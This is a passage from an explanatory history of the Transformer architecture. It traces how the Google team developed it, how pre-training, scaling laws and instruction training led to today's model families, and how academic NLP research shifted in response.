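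Universities contributed more by training the authors. The clearest case is Vaswani, who took a doctorate at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2014. According to Dawson (2023), in *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT*, his supervisor David Chiang considered him one of the first people to see the potential of deep learning for NLP, in 2011. He built a GPU workstation in his office when few people in the field saw the point of one. With Kevin Knight's group at USC, he showed that neural language models improved machine translation, and he joined Google Brain only in 2016, a year before the paper. Parmar took a master's degree at USC in 2015 and met Vaswani when he gave a guest lecture there. Dawson was writing for the university, which had an interest in claiming its graduates, but the dates and Vaswani's earlier papers support the main point, that his expertise in neural translation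 came from a university.

Shazeer studied at Duke University and had been at Google since 2000. Uszkoreit, the son of a computational linguist, abandoned a doctorate after a Google internship in 2005. He said on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z that universities at the time offered no comparable chance to do exciting machine learning that also affected products. At Google he could run an algorithm on a thousand machines.

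### How the project began

Accounts of how the work started come from interviews given years later, after the paper had become famous, so the details are uncertain. Uszkoreit told a16z that about two years before publication, it became clear that recurrent networks were too slow for the amount of data Google had. As far as he knew, Google never trained its first neural translation system on all the sentence pairs it had collected for the older phrase-based one.

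Uszkoreit's group was working on problems from Google's search engine, where there was a thousand to ten thousand times more text. There they kept finding that very simple networks beat recurrent ones. The simple networks trained 10 to 20 times faster, and in some cases 100 times, so they could learn from far more text. Some of them treated a text as a "bag of words", averaging the word vectors without regard to order, so they could never capture what word order contributes to meaning. Uszkoreit wanted a design that was as easy to run in parallel but could take word order into account.

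Shazeer reached a similar view by thinking about hardware. In *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch, he explained that computers do arithmetic quickly but move data slowly. A chip multiplying one vector by a table of weights spends 99 per cent of its time reading the table from memory. It has to process many examples at once to make this worthwhile, but their stored states then fill the memory and limit the size of the network. A Transformer avoids the problem by processing all the words of a text together. Shazeer said he overheard colleagues in a hallway proposing to replace recurrent networks with attention, and joined them.

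In an interview carried by NBC Chicago, Polosukhin described a brainstorming lunch, after which he went back to his desk and built what may have been the first Transformer. In his TED talk *How Competition Is Stifling AI Breakthroughs*, Jones also remembered lunches and whiteboards, and stressed that managers did not pressure the group to choose a particular project or publish a certain number of papers.

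The inventors' recollections only partly support the idea that Google invented the Transformer because Google Translate needed to be faster. Vaswani told Dawson that he had wanted a universal model that could handle every kind of data and pass information between the different kinds. In NVIDIA's *What Is a Transformer Model?*, he called translation "a good vehicle to validate self-attention" because it involves relationships between both near and distant words. Hindsight may have influenced these statements, but they fit Uszkoreit's account, in which the pressure came from search as much as translation.

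Seven of the authors met on stage in March 2024 at a conference held by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Jones said that the group had started removing pieces of the model to see how much worse it would get, and it got better. The title *Attention Is All You Need* came from that discovery. So the team started with a more complicated model and arrived at the simpler published design by experiment.

### What did Google supply?

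A well-equipped university group could have afforded every translation experiment in the Transformer paper. Besides the base and big models, Vaswani and colleagues list 18 variations on the base model. If each variation took about as long to train as the base model, 12 hours on eight GPUs, the paper's translation runs add up to roughly 3,300 GPU hours, or 17 days on one eight-GPU machine. Britz and colleagues used over 75 times as many GPU hours to compare recurrent translation models. The Transformer's training data was also public.

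The unpublished experiments are harder to estimate. According to the paper's contribution note, Parmar tested "countless" variants in two successive codebases, and Kaiser and Gomez spent "countless long days" on Tensor2Tensor, but the paper gives no total. If each variant took as long to train as the base model, one eight-GPU machine would have needed 50 days for 100 variants and 500 days for 1,000. A university could manage the first but probably not the second, and the evidence does not settle which is closer. Google's advantage in either case was that it could run many experiments at once, so the group learned the result of an idea within a day or so.

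The software and the engineers probably mattered more than the hardware. According to the contribution note, Tensor2Tensor greatly improved the results and "massively" accelerated the research. Uszkoreit described Tensor2Tensor as a library of exceptionally good and fast implementations of many deep learning techniques. He thought nobody was a leading expert on all the necessary pieces, from attention to training methods, and called the project a good example of an "industrial approach to scientific research". Eight people rarely work as equals on one design in a university, because each doctoral student normally needs separate work for a thesis.

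When an interviewer suggested that only a large company could have produced the Transformer, Uszkoreit disagreed. He thought that being in a company mattered because of the incentives, but that its size was less important. He runs a company himself, and Jones's account complicates the argument, since the freedom he described, from management and publication targets, is what universities traditionally promise. Uszkoreit also said that Google's research had come to feel "much more academic" once deep learning took over, because nobody yet knew how to put it into products, and he credited academics with GPUs for the return of deep learning. Google's research environment was much like a good university's, with more machines and engineers.

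### Would academics have found the same design?

The best reason to think someone else would have invented the Transformer is how close several groups had come. By May 2017 every major component had been published, and three years of papers from Montreal, Stanford, Edinburgh, Google and Facebook had been moving in the same direction. Everyone who trained recurrent translators knew they were slow. Facebook's system already had no recurrence, and changing one kind of layer would have turned it into something like a Transformer.

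The pseudonymous essayist Gwern believes that the Transformer came out of a huge amount of trial and error. Gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers* makes the design look almost inevitable by rebuilding it step by step, but it is weak evidence about how the design arose in 2017, because the route is deliberately imaginary and uses later ideas. It goes from word counts to word vectors, then to networks that slide over a window of words. Next, every word affects every other through fixed weights, as in MLP-Mixer, which dates from 2021. The next step makes the weights depend on the words. Gwern calls the move from there to queries, keys and values the trickiest step.

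The history of the Transformer's parts also gives some reason for doubt. The Edinburgh group and Lin's group both used attention within a text but kept the recurrent network. Fast weight programmers had existed for 26 years without anybody developing them into a Transformer, although the price of computing in the 1990s explains much of that delay. The groups that had removed recurrence from translation worked for companies, where slow training was the biggest problem because they had the most data.

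Academic NLP researchers may also have been pursuing other approaches. Ellie Pavlick, of Brown University and Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that at a workshop Google held for academics in New York, Uszkoreit stressed how "aggressively" the model was not designed with any insights from language. Researchers who hoped to improve their systems by building in knowledge of grammar had little reason to try such a design. This explanation applies less to groups such as Montreal's, whose recurrent translation models also contained hardly any linguistics.

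Someone else would very probably have built a good translator from attention alone within a year or two. Facebook was the most likely place. A university group could have done it, but there is only a moderate case that academics would have been first. A university version might also have come with fewer tested variants and without software that others could use immediately. The exact 2017 design, with its particular attention heads, layer sizes and training schedule, is the part least likely to have been reproduced independently, but the team's own variations had shown that several of those details could change without much loss of quality.

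## How did one translation model lead to today's model families?

The 2017 Transformer learned from sentences that people had already translated. English-to-French translation had 36 million such examples, but few tasks have that many, and a typical NLP benchmark has between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand. Ordinary text is close to unlimited. Researchers turned the Transformer into GPT and BERT by training it first on ordinary text (pre-training) and then on a particular task (fine-tuning), a method they took from work on recurrent networks.

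### Pre-training with recurrent networks

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) at Google trained a recurrent network to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. With random starting weights and 25,000 labelled reviews, it misjudged 13.5 per cent of the test reviews, and training broke down if they made the network bigger. They then tried training the network to compress a review into a single vector and reproduce the review from it, which needs no labels, before training it on the labelled reviews. This reduced the error to 7.24 per cent. Training it first to predict the next word also worked, though how well is unclear, because the paper gives the error as 7.64 per cent in a table and 8.98 per cent in the text.

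*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) made the method practical for small datasets. Jeremy Howard worked at the teaching and research group fast.ai and the University of San Francisco, and Sebastian Ruder at a university research centre in Galway and a Dublin company, Aylien. They trained their system, ULMFiT, to predict the next word, first on 103 million words of Wikipedia and then on text from the target task, before training it on labelled examples. This last step can overwrite what the network has already learned, so Howard and Ruder adjusted only the top layer at first, added one more layer after each pass through the data, and changed lower layers in smaller steps than upper ones.

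ULMFiT's error on the same film reviews was 4.6 per cent, about a third of the error of Dai and Le's network without pre-training. Some of that gain came from better training methods, but none came from the Transformer. With 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on ten times as many.

ELMo, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) described in *Deep contextualized word representations*, came from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, and the University of Washington. It consists of two recurrent language models, one predicting the next word from left to right and the other predicting the previous word from right to left. Running both over a sentence gives each word a set of states that depend on its neighbours, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". In word2vec and GloVe it has only one. A system for a particular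 task then receives a weighted sum of these states:

$$\text{ELMo}_k=\gamma\sum_j s_j\,h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ is the state for word $k$ in layer $j$. The task system learns the layer weights $s_j$, which add up to 1, and the overall scale $\gamma$, while the language models stay frozen. Peters and colleagues added ELMo to existing systems for six tasks and beat the best published result on each. On SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8.

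### Three ways to use the Transformer

Between 2018 and 2019 three teams built pre-trained models from the Transformer's decoder alone, its encoder alone, and both together.

OpenAI's GPT, from June 2018, uses only the Transformer's decoder. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT paper, had also co-written Google's 2014 paper on recurrent translation. GPT is pre-trained to predict the next word. The sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" gives it nine predictions to make: "you" from "Thank", "for" from "Thank you", and so on up to "week". Because the decoder's mask hides the later words, the network can make all nine in one pass.

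Google's BERT followed in October (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). It used only the encoder, so each word could draw on the words to its right as well as its left. Ordinary next-word prediction would not work as training, because the next word would already be in the network's input. Instead, the training program picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random, and the network learns to fill in the gaps, as in "Thank you for ___ me to your party ___ week". To restore "inviting", BERT can use the words after the gap, which GPT could not.

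A network trained only on text with gaps might do badly on real text, which has none. BERT's training program therefore blanks out only 80 per cent of the chosen words, replaces another 10 per cent with random words and leaves the rest unchanged. BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence had followed another in the source. A model of this kind can classify texts or mark the answer in a passage, but it is not built to write a summary.

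Another Google team, which included the Transformer co-author Noam Shazeer, kept both the encoder and the decoder. Their T5 model, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), also fills gaps, but a gap can cover several words. The encoder reads "Thank you ___ me to your party ___ week", with a numbered marker in each gap, and the decoder writes "for inviting" and "last" with the matching markers.

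T5 also treats every task as turning one text into another. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", it should write "Das ist gut." To classify a pair of sentences, it writes the name of the class. For a benchmark that requires a similarity score between 1 and 5, it writes the number as text, rounded to the nearest 0.2.

### What did design, pre-training and scale each add?

Credit for the progress of this period is hard to divide, though accounts often give all of it to the Transformer. Devlin and colleagues compared several systems on GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and the average scores illustrate the difficulty.

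| System | Network | Use of the pre-trained weights | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent system with ELMo | Recurrent, both directions | Frozen | 71.0 |
| GPT | Transformer decoder | Fine-tuned | 75.1 |
| BERT, base | Transformer encoder, about GPT's size | Fine-tuned | 79.6 |
| BERT, large | Transformer encoder, three times as many weights | Fine-tuned | 82.1 |

GPT's lead of 4.1 points over the ELMo system can't be credited to self-attention alone, since GPT also fine-tuned its weights and read in only one direction. BERT scored another 4.5 points higher with nearly the same network at the same size as GPT, but it trained on more text. To isolate the effect of reading direction, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right BERT on the same data. When neither version used the sentence-order exercise, the one that read in both directions scored 1.8 points higher on MNLI, GLUE's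 largest task, and 10 points higher on SQuAD, where a word's vector needs to reflect what comes after it.

Pre-training made the biggest difference on tasks with little labelled data. Raffel and colleagues trained the same Transformer with and without it:

| Benchmark | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 66.22 | 83.28 |
| SQuAD | 50.31 | 80.88 |
| English to German, BLEU | 25.86 | 26.98 |
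| English to French, BLEU | 39.77 | 39.82 |

The gaps on GLUE and SQuAD probably overstate the effect of pre-training, because a network of 220 million weights is a poor choice for small datasets without it. A smaller network might have done better when trained from scratch. Pre-training added almost nothing in English-to-French translation, which had millions of sentence pairs to train on, so the 2017 team, working on translation, had little reason to want it.

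To isolate the effect of the design, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained Transformers and recurrent networks on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020). Near the start of a passage, the recurrent networks predicted the next token as well as Transformers with the same number of weights, but they fell behind further in. This fits the earlier finding that an improved recurrent translator could match the Transformer, since sentences are short. The Transformer's advantage in quality seems to depend on having a lot of earlier text.

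In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT-led study, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformer and recurrent language models and compared how much compute they needed to predict equally well. The recurrent models needed 7.9 times as much to reach a modest standard of prediction and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. At 2017 compute levels they needed about 77 times as much, and the researchers extrapolated that they would need 352 times as much at 2023 levels.

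The last figure is uncertain, because the largest Transformer trained in the study had only 29 million weights, and far more work has gone into tuning Transformers than large recurrent networks. The study's recurrent network also lacked attention, which universities had already added to such networks, so the gap combines the benefit of attention with that of removing recurrence. Still, the Transformer's advantage clearly grew with the available compute.

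Scale alone also helped. In tests of BERT, accuracy on MNLI rose from 77.9 per cent with three layers to 81.9 with six, 84.4 with twelve and 86.6 with a wider network of 24. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked the results that teams submitted to a benchmark leaderboard. He told Quanta Magazine that more and more of them came from scaling up old or simple ideas. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute grew about ten-million-fold over a decade.

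Pre-training, first developed on recurrent networks, accounts for most of the early jump in scores on small benchmarks. The Transformer made it much cheaper to pre-train on long texts, and companies then spent far more on it. These contributions can't be divided into percentage shares, because the Transformer's value depends on the scale of training.

### Scaling laws

By 2020 it was plain that larger models did better, but not by how much, or whether to spend money on more weights or more text. Kaplan and colleagues trained many Transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and looked for regularities in the loss. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. With the best use of a training budget $C$, they found

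$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5 per cent. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 1.78 and the probability rises to 17 per cent. With a thousand times the compute, the probability reaches 24 per cent. These gains are small for the compute used, but very steady. A laboratory could therefore run small experiments, extend the trend, and know roughly how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it. The number of layers and their width hardly mattered if the total number of weights stayed the same.

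Training a model takes roughly $C = 6ND$ compute, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best $N$ grows as $C^{0.73}$, which means using ten times the compute to train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. They advised building very large models and ending training well before the models stopped improving.

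Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion weights, and concluded that weights and text should grow in equal proportion. For ten times the compute, both should be 3.2 times as large. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and beat Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

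The 2022 result is usually summarized as 20 training tokens for every weight. Substituting $D = 20N$ into $C = 6ND$ gives $C = 120N^2$, so 3 × 10²³ operations call for 50 billion weights and a trillion tokens. OpenAI used roughly that many operations to train GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), only one or two tokens for each.

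*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the disagreement between the two studies to extrapolation from the early part of training runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found other faults in the 2020 study: its models were small, it left the word-vector tables out of the count of weights, and it used the same warm-up period for every model size. They estimate that the corrected rule was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 budgets, a much smaller gain than the change of design brought.

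The 2022 law made text as important as chips for the laboratories. It also favoured smaller models, which are cheaper to fine-tune and run. Many developers have since trained on far more than 20 tokens per weight. The rule minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model, which can matter more if it is widely used.

### Prompts and instructions

GPT-3 came out in June 2020 and was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. It was still a decoder that predicted the next token, but people could use it without fine-tuning. Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan worked on both GPT-3 and the 2020 scaling study.

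Prompting had appeared with GPT-2 in 2019. A model that continues text will often produce a summary if its input, called a prompt, ends with "TL;DR:", the internet abbreviation that usually comes before one. With GPT-3, a prompt could also contain examples. If someone types "cheese: fromage", "bread: pain" and "milk:" on separate lines, the most likely continuation is "lait". The model's weights do not change. The examples are part of the text from which it predicts the next token, and attention lets every later position use them.

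Nazneen Rajani, who later founded Collinear AI, told Quanta Magazine it was startling to teach a model a new task in three or four lines of plain language. Yejin Choi, who studies common-sense knowledge, found that GPT-2's output on that subject was nearly worthless, while about two thirds of GPT-3's was good.

A model trained only to continue text may answer a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction training deals with this in two stages. First, people write good responses to sample requests, and the developers fine-tune the model on them. Then people rank several of the model's responses to the same request, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the model to score well with that network. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to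 answers from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many weights. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built with this kind of training.

The scaling laws do not capture gains like those from instruction training, which Gundlach and colleagues note makes a model more useful without making its pre-training more efficient. More recently, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improves a model as much as ten times the pre-training compute would, though the model then costs much more to run.

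### How the models reached universities

Pre-training took so much computation that most academics could not have used these models if the developers had published only papers. Raffel and colleagues put BERT's pre-training at about 137 billion tokens. By the $6ND$ formula, the large version needed about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, which would have taken one GPU of the kind used for the first Transformer 11 months. But Google released the code and the trained weights. With those weights, anyone could reproduce the results in the BERT paper in a few hours on a single GPU. To adapt the large model to a yes-or-no question, a researcher added only 2,048 weights to the existing 340 million and then fine-tuned the model.

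ELMo, ULMFiT and T5 were also free to download, so companies, universities and nonprofits were all sharing models this way. Thousands of projects could then build on one expensive training run. As a result, much academic work also started from a model that a company had designed and trained on text it had chosen.

Another obstacle was software. Google had written BERT in TensorFlow, its own programming framework, while many university groups preferred PyTorch, which came from Facebook. In November 2018, within weeks of BERT's release, a start-up called Hugging Face, which had been making a chatbot, published a PyTorch version. The company expanded the code into a free library, Transformers, which loads models from many developers with much the same commands, and added a website where anyone can upload model weights. A student could then compare BERT with another model by changing little more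 than a name in a program.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) searched 7,650 papers from the three main ACL conferences for the term "language model" and its common abbreviations. At ACL 2020, less than two years after BERT, 35 per cent of papers contained one of them, and by the end of 2023 the share was 84 per cent. Papers that mention language models don't necessarily use them, and the count begins too late to show the first rush. Downloads also can't explain the whole rise, because researchers could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's own service.

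### The families in December 2026

Zhu and Rzeszotarski also traced which models descend from which. GPT-3.5, for instance, is GPT-3 with further training. The models in some families share weights in this way, while those in others share only a maker and a general design. These are the main families in current use, with two public-interest families added for comparison.

| Family | Maker | Type of institution | Can anyone download the weights? |
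|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | US company that began as a nonprofit | GPT-2 and earlier, and a separate open-weight line |
| Claude | Anthropic | US company | No |
| Gemini | Google | US company | No, but yes for its smaller relative, Gemma |
| Llama, later Muse | Meta | US company | Llama |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Chinese company | Most models |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Chinese company | Yes |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Chinese company | Yes, for recent models |
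| Mistral | Mistral AI | French company | Many models |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | US nonprofit | Yes, with training data and code |
| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Public universities and a public computing centre | Yes, with training data and code |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models available to the public, and Chinese companies make the best ones that anyone can download. The makers of closed models publish little about their designs. Nearly all published designs descend from GPT's decoder, though some makers have replaced part of the attention with mechanisms that need less computation. Many use a mixture of experts, in which the network has many alternative feed-forward layers and sends each token through only a few of them.

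The decoder's dominance would have been hard to predict from the 2018 benchmarks, where BERT beat GPT on every GLUE task. The most likely reason for the reversal is that a decoder can classify text by writing the name of the class, whereas BERT needs a new output layer and labelled examples for each task. Once prompts worked well enough, one decoder could handle tasks that had needed many fine-tuned encoders. Encoders descended from BERT are still used where speed and cost matter more than flexibility, as in search and sorting documents.

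## What did academic researchers drop, and what did they take up?

Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7 per cent of the ACL Anthology's papers from 2021 cited BERT, which Google had released three years earlier. They found only two other papers that had ever been cited by at least a fifth of the Anthology's papers in a single year. These were the Transformer paper, with 27 per cent in 2021, and GloVe.

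Citations may overstate the use of BERT, since a paper can mention it only as background. The Transformer figure is too low, because a group that fine-tuned BERT was running a Transformer whether or not it cited the 2017 paper. The gap between the two figures suggests that most academics encountered the Transformer in a pre-trained model they could download.

### Apply it everywhere, then look for flaws

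Gururaja and colleagues used the citation counts mainly to check what their 26 interviewees had told them. They spoke to each person for about an hour between November 2022 and May 2023, and asked what the field was like when the person started their career, what it was like now, and what had changed in between. Just over two thirds of the interviewees worked at universities and the rest at companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the first month of the interviews and GPT-4 in the fifth, so people were describing the present while it was changing abruptly.

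Many interviewees described the same cycle. After an important paper, groups hurry to show that the method works on one task after another, which Gururaja and colleagues call the exploit phase. With BERT, this meant taking the free weights, fine-tuning them on an untried benchmark, and reporting a higher score. Most interviewees gave such work low status because it was easy and likely to succeed. It also attracts many citations, and one interviewee, asked to identify their own exploit work, suggested sorting their publications by citation count. Others thought the rush was useful because it shows where a method helps, and the obvious ideas that fail point to new problems.

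The exploit phase ends when another high score no longer surprises reviewers. In the explore phase that follows, researchers study what the method has learned, whether it is biased, and how to get the same result with less data or compute. Some try new designs, and eventually one of these restarts the cycle.

Interviewees disagreed about whether scaling up models counted as exploit work. Some called it a reliable recipe, which implies that it did. A minority thought the largest models did things nobody could have predicted from smaller ones, and that outsiders underestimated the engineering involved. Most put prompting in the exploit phase, and one compared it to poking at the model.

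Gururaja and colleagues summarized the cycle from interviewees' recollections and did not measure when one phase gave way to the next. The interviewees were more specific when they compared it with earlier cycles. Part-of-speech tagging had kept researchers busy for about 20 years, but models now reached top scores on new benchmarks within a few years or even months. One teacher's new students needed a few weeks to get started instead of six months, largely because of shared software. Several interviewees thought the field had never concentrated on so few methods. One knew colleagues from linguistics departments who had left NLP because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

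### Three rounds of abandoned work

Quanta Magazine's 2025 oral history, with 19 current and former NLP researchers, has more detail on what people gave up. Its speakers describe people dropping work in three rounds, after BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, for different reasons each time.

When BERT came out, researchers abandoned many projects because fine-tuning BERT gave better results, according to Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, remembered her group deciding that it would have to work on BERT because that was the trend. Researchers took up BERTology, the nickname for work on what the model had learned and why it worked. They also built harder benchmarks, since models were reaching top scores on the old ones much faster than expected. Academics could still start new projects because anyone could download BERT.

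In 2020, Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics. He felt he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Christopher Potts of Stanford University set out to show his group that the model would fail at logic questions, but had to admit that it was more than a novelty.

But academics could not switch to GPT-3 as easily as they had to BERT. OpenAI kept the model private and charged for access, and for a while many researchers frowned on papers that were mainly about it. Critics called such work "API science", after the interface people used to send text to the model, and objected that nobody could reproduce an experiment on a private product. Rogers gave up an idea for a new benchmark because testing GPT-3 on it seemed to her like testing a company's product for free. Others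 replied that researchers had to study the best models, whoever owned them.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended much of that hesitation. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. R. Thomas McCoy of Yale University said that researchers on single projects are beaten to a result all the time, but ChatGPT had made whole types of research uninteresting or impractical for academics. At EMNLP, a leading ACL conference held a week later, people asked each other what was left to work on. Doctoral students who had already begun their dissertations had to change direction, and some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, knew nobody who left, although some became cynical and stopped trying.

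When EMNLP met again a year later, Dugan saw hall after hall of work on prompting and evaluating language models. McCoy complained that researchers had become "LLM-ologists", and that too few of them insisted on models whose training data they could inspect. Ellie Pavlick pleaded guilty to studying language models for their own sake, but argued that nobody will now understand language without explaining what these models do. The speakers' own new subjects varied more than Dugan's description implies:

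- Yejin Choi studied the models' limits, and found that GPT models that seemed good at multiplication failed on three- and four-digit numbers.
- Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India took up cultural knowledge. Many Indian developers planned to run a model in English and translate its output, but a word problem about sharing a key lime pie makes little sense in Hindi if the reader has never heard of one.
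- Beltagy and his colleagues began building a fully open model from scratch, which became OLMo.
- Michael moved to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.

Potts had worked for years on sentiment classification, which means judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative feeling. He now sees it as peripheral to a field focused on generating text.

A journalist chose these 19 people, several had moved to companies, and all were looking back at events that had since become famous. Their statements that problems vanished overnight are impressions. Gururaja and colleagues heard similar claims that NLP was "solved", but when they asked what this meant, most people made the weaker claim that a model can solve a particular dataset but hardly ever the problem behind it. The 19 people's accounts are better evidence of what researchers stopped working on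 than of what machines could do.

The three rounds of dropped work also had different causes. After BERT, researchers dropped work because of pre-training and free weights. After GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the causes were scale, instruction training and a company's control of the model. All three models used the Transformer, but it had been available for more than a year before the first round began.

### Which topics grew and which shrank?

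Counts of papers show a slower change than these memories, and one that began earlier. Liang and Yu, in *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, took ACL Anthology papers from 2010 to September 2022, had a program group them by the content of their titles and abstracts, and matched the groups to the topics that ACL uses for submissions. For each topic $X$ and year $Y$ they calculated

$$\text{shift ratio}=\frac{P(\text{topic }X \mid \text{published in year }Y)}{P(\text{topic }X \mid \text{published before year }Y)}$$

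For instance, if parsing made up 10 per cent of papers before 2018 and 6 per cent in 2018, its ratio for 2018 would be 0.6. A ratio below 1 means the topic's share fell, but the number of papers on it may still have risen because the field was growing so fast.

The five topics that gained most were language modelling, text generation, question answering, computational social science, and work that combines language with images or robots. The five that lost most were grammar correction, datasets and evaluation, tagging and parsing, machine translation, and speech. These include translation and parsing, the two tasks on which the 2017 team had tested the Transformer.

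Liang and Yu call 2016 the turning point and attribute it to the Transformer, GPT and BERT, but the earliest of these appeared in June 2017. Recurrent networks are a more plausible cause, because by 2016 they could translate and write fluent sentences, and any group could train a small one. The date is also uncertain, since Liang and Yu seem to have read it off the yearly ratios without testing whether another year fits better. Each ratio compares a year with all the earlier years combined, so a gradual change tends to show up late. If the date is wrong, the change more likely began before 2016 than after it.

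*Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Fudan University, also describes a change that began before the Transformer and sped up afterwards. It uses "paradigm" for the format in which researchers pose a task, and traces how tasks moved from one format to another. Programs used to find the organisations in "Google was founded in 1998" by labelling each word. Later systems received the sentence with a request to find the organisations in it, and marked the answer in the text, as in a reading test. To classify the review "I love this movie", a researcher can add "It was ___" and have a language model fill the gap. If the model fills it with "fantastic", the review counts as positive.

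Sun and colleagues list the first paper for each such move, 26 in all. The earliest moves were in parsing, which a 2015 paper treated as translation and a 2016 paper treated as language modelling, both before the Transformer. Only three of the 26 moves date from before 2018, while ten date from 2020, four of them from the GPT-3 paper. The list covers a handful of tasks and does not show how many researchers followed each first paper. Together with the topic counts, though, it supports the view that older neural networks began the turn away from specialised methods and large pre-trained Transformers sped it up.

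Liang and Yu found that papers with an author from the best-resourced tenth of institutions were more likely to be on growing topics. They had spending data only for American universities, so they estimated the resources of all other institutions, including companies, from publication records. On universities held back for testing, the estimates explained about 41 per cent of the variation in spending. Citation and publication counts had the most weight in the estimates, so the study's measure of resources is partly a measure of existing prominence.

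Studies focused on language and people were prominent in the 1970s and 1980s, declined in the 1990s and 2000s, and have been rising again since the late 2010s, according to *The Nature of NLP* (2025). For that paper, Pramanick, Hou and colleagues labelled the contributions in almost 2,000 abstracts and trained a model to do the same for about 29,000 papers. This rise can coincide with the decline of parsing because a paper that tests whether BERT has learned grammar contributes knowledge about language without building a parser.

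### How many papers are about large language models?

The sharpest change in subject came after ChatGPT. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, searched titles and abstracts for 90 terms connected with such models. Their counts of matching papers give these percentages for three ACL conferences and for ICLR, a general machine learning conference:

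| Conference | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 28 | 42 | 77 |
| EMNLP | 38 | 56 | 81 |
| NAACL | 33 | – | 68 |
| ICLR | 13 | 16 | 30 |

The search was broad. When Kostikova and colleagues had a language model read the matching abstracts, it classified about a tenth of those from this group of conferences as not mentioning LLMs at all. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a small language model instead of search terms to classify papers from 77 computer science conferences. Their figures for 2024 were lower, at over 60 per cent for the NLP conferences and about 20 per cent for the machine learning ones. Zhu and Rzeszotarski's figure for the end of 2023 is higher, at 84 per cent, because they looked for "language model" anywhere in a paper.

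At ACL 2025, 67 per cent of papers had "LLM" in the title or abstract, according to a keynote reported by richiem, an attendee, in *ACL 2025 Reflections*. This does not show a fall from 77 per cent, because that figure came from a search for 90 terms, and a single abbreviation matches fewer papers. Topics also kept changing. The 2026 call for papers, on ACL's *Main Conference* page, lists agents built on language models and models that write computer code as separate subjects.

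A paper that mentions LLMs may be about almost anything, including parsing or a little-studied language, so these figures do not mean that three quarters of the field does the same work. The review forum CSPaper reported that the two largest areas at ACL 2025 were applications, with 13.1 per cent, and datasets and evaluation, with 12.4 per cent. Datasets and evaluation was one of Liang and Yu's five declining topics up to 2022. Speakers in the oral history remembered that researchers responded to each new model by writing harder tests, which fits the topic's size in 2025, although a topic can be large and still be losing share.

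By 2022 the Transformer had been the standard design in NLP for several years, but only about a third of papers at these conferences matched a list that included earlier pre-trained models. The share more than doubled in two years, without any change in architecture comparable to the Transformer. The increase is therefore more likely due to a product that showed everyone what scale and instruction training could do than to the architecture itself.

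### From ACL venues to machine learning conferences

Researchers also began to publish outside ACL venues. BERT had appeared at one of them, NAACL, but many of the papers that set the agenda for large models appeared elsewhere. GPT-3, OpenAI's work on instruction training and DeepMind's 2022 scaling study were all published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) tested whether NLP researchers were also moving away from ACL venues.

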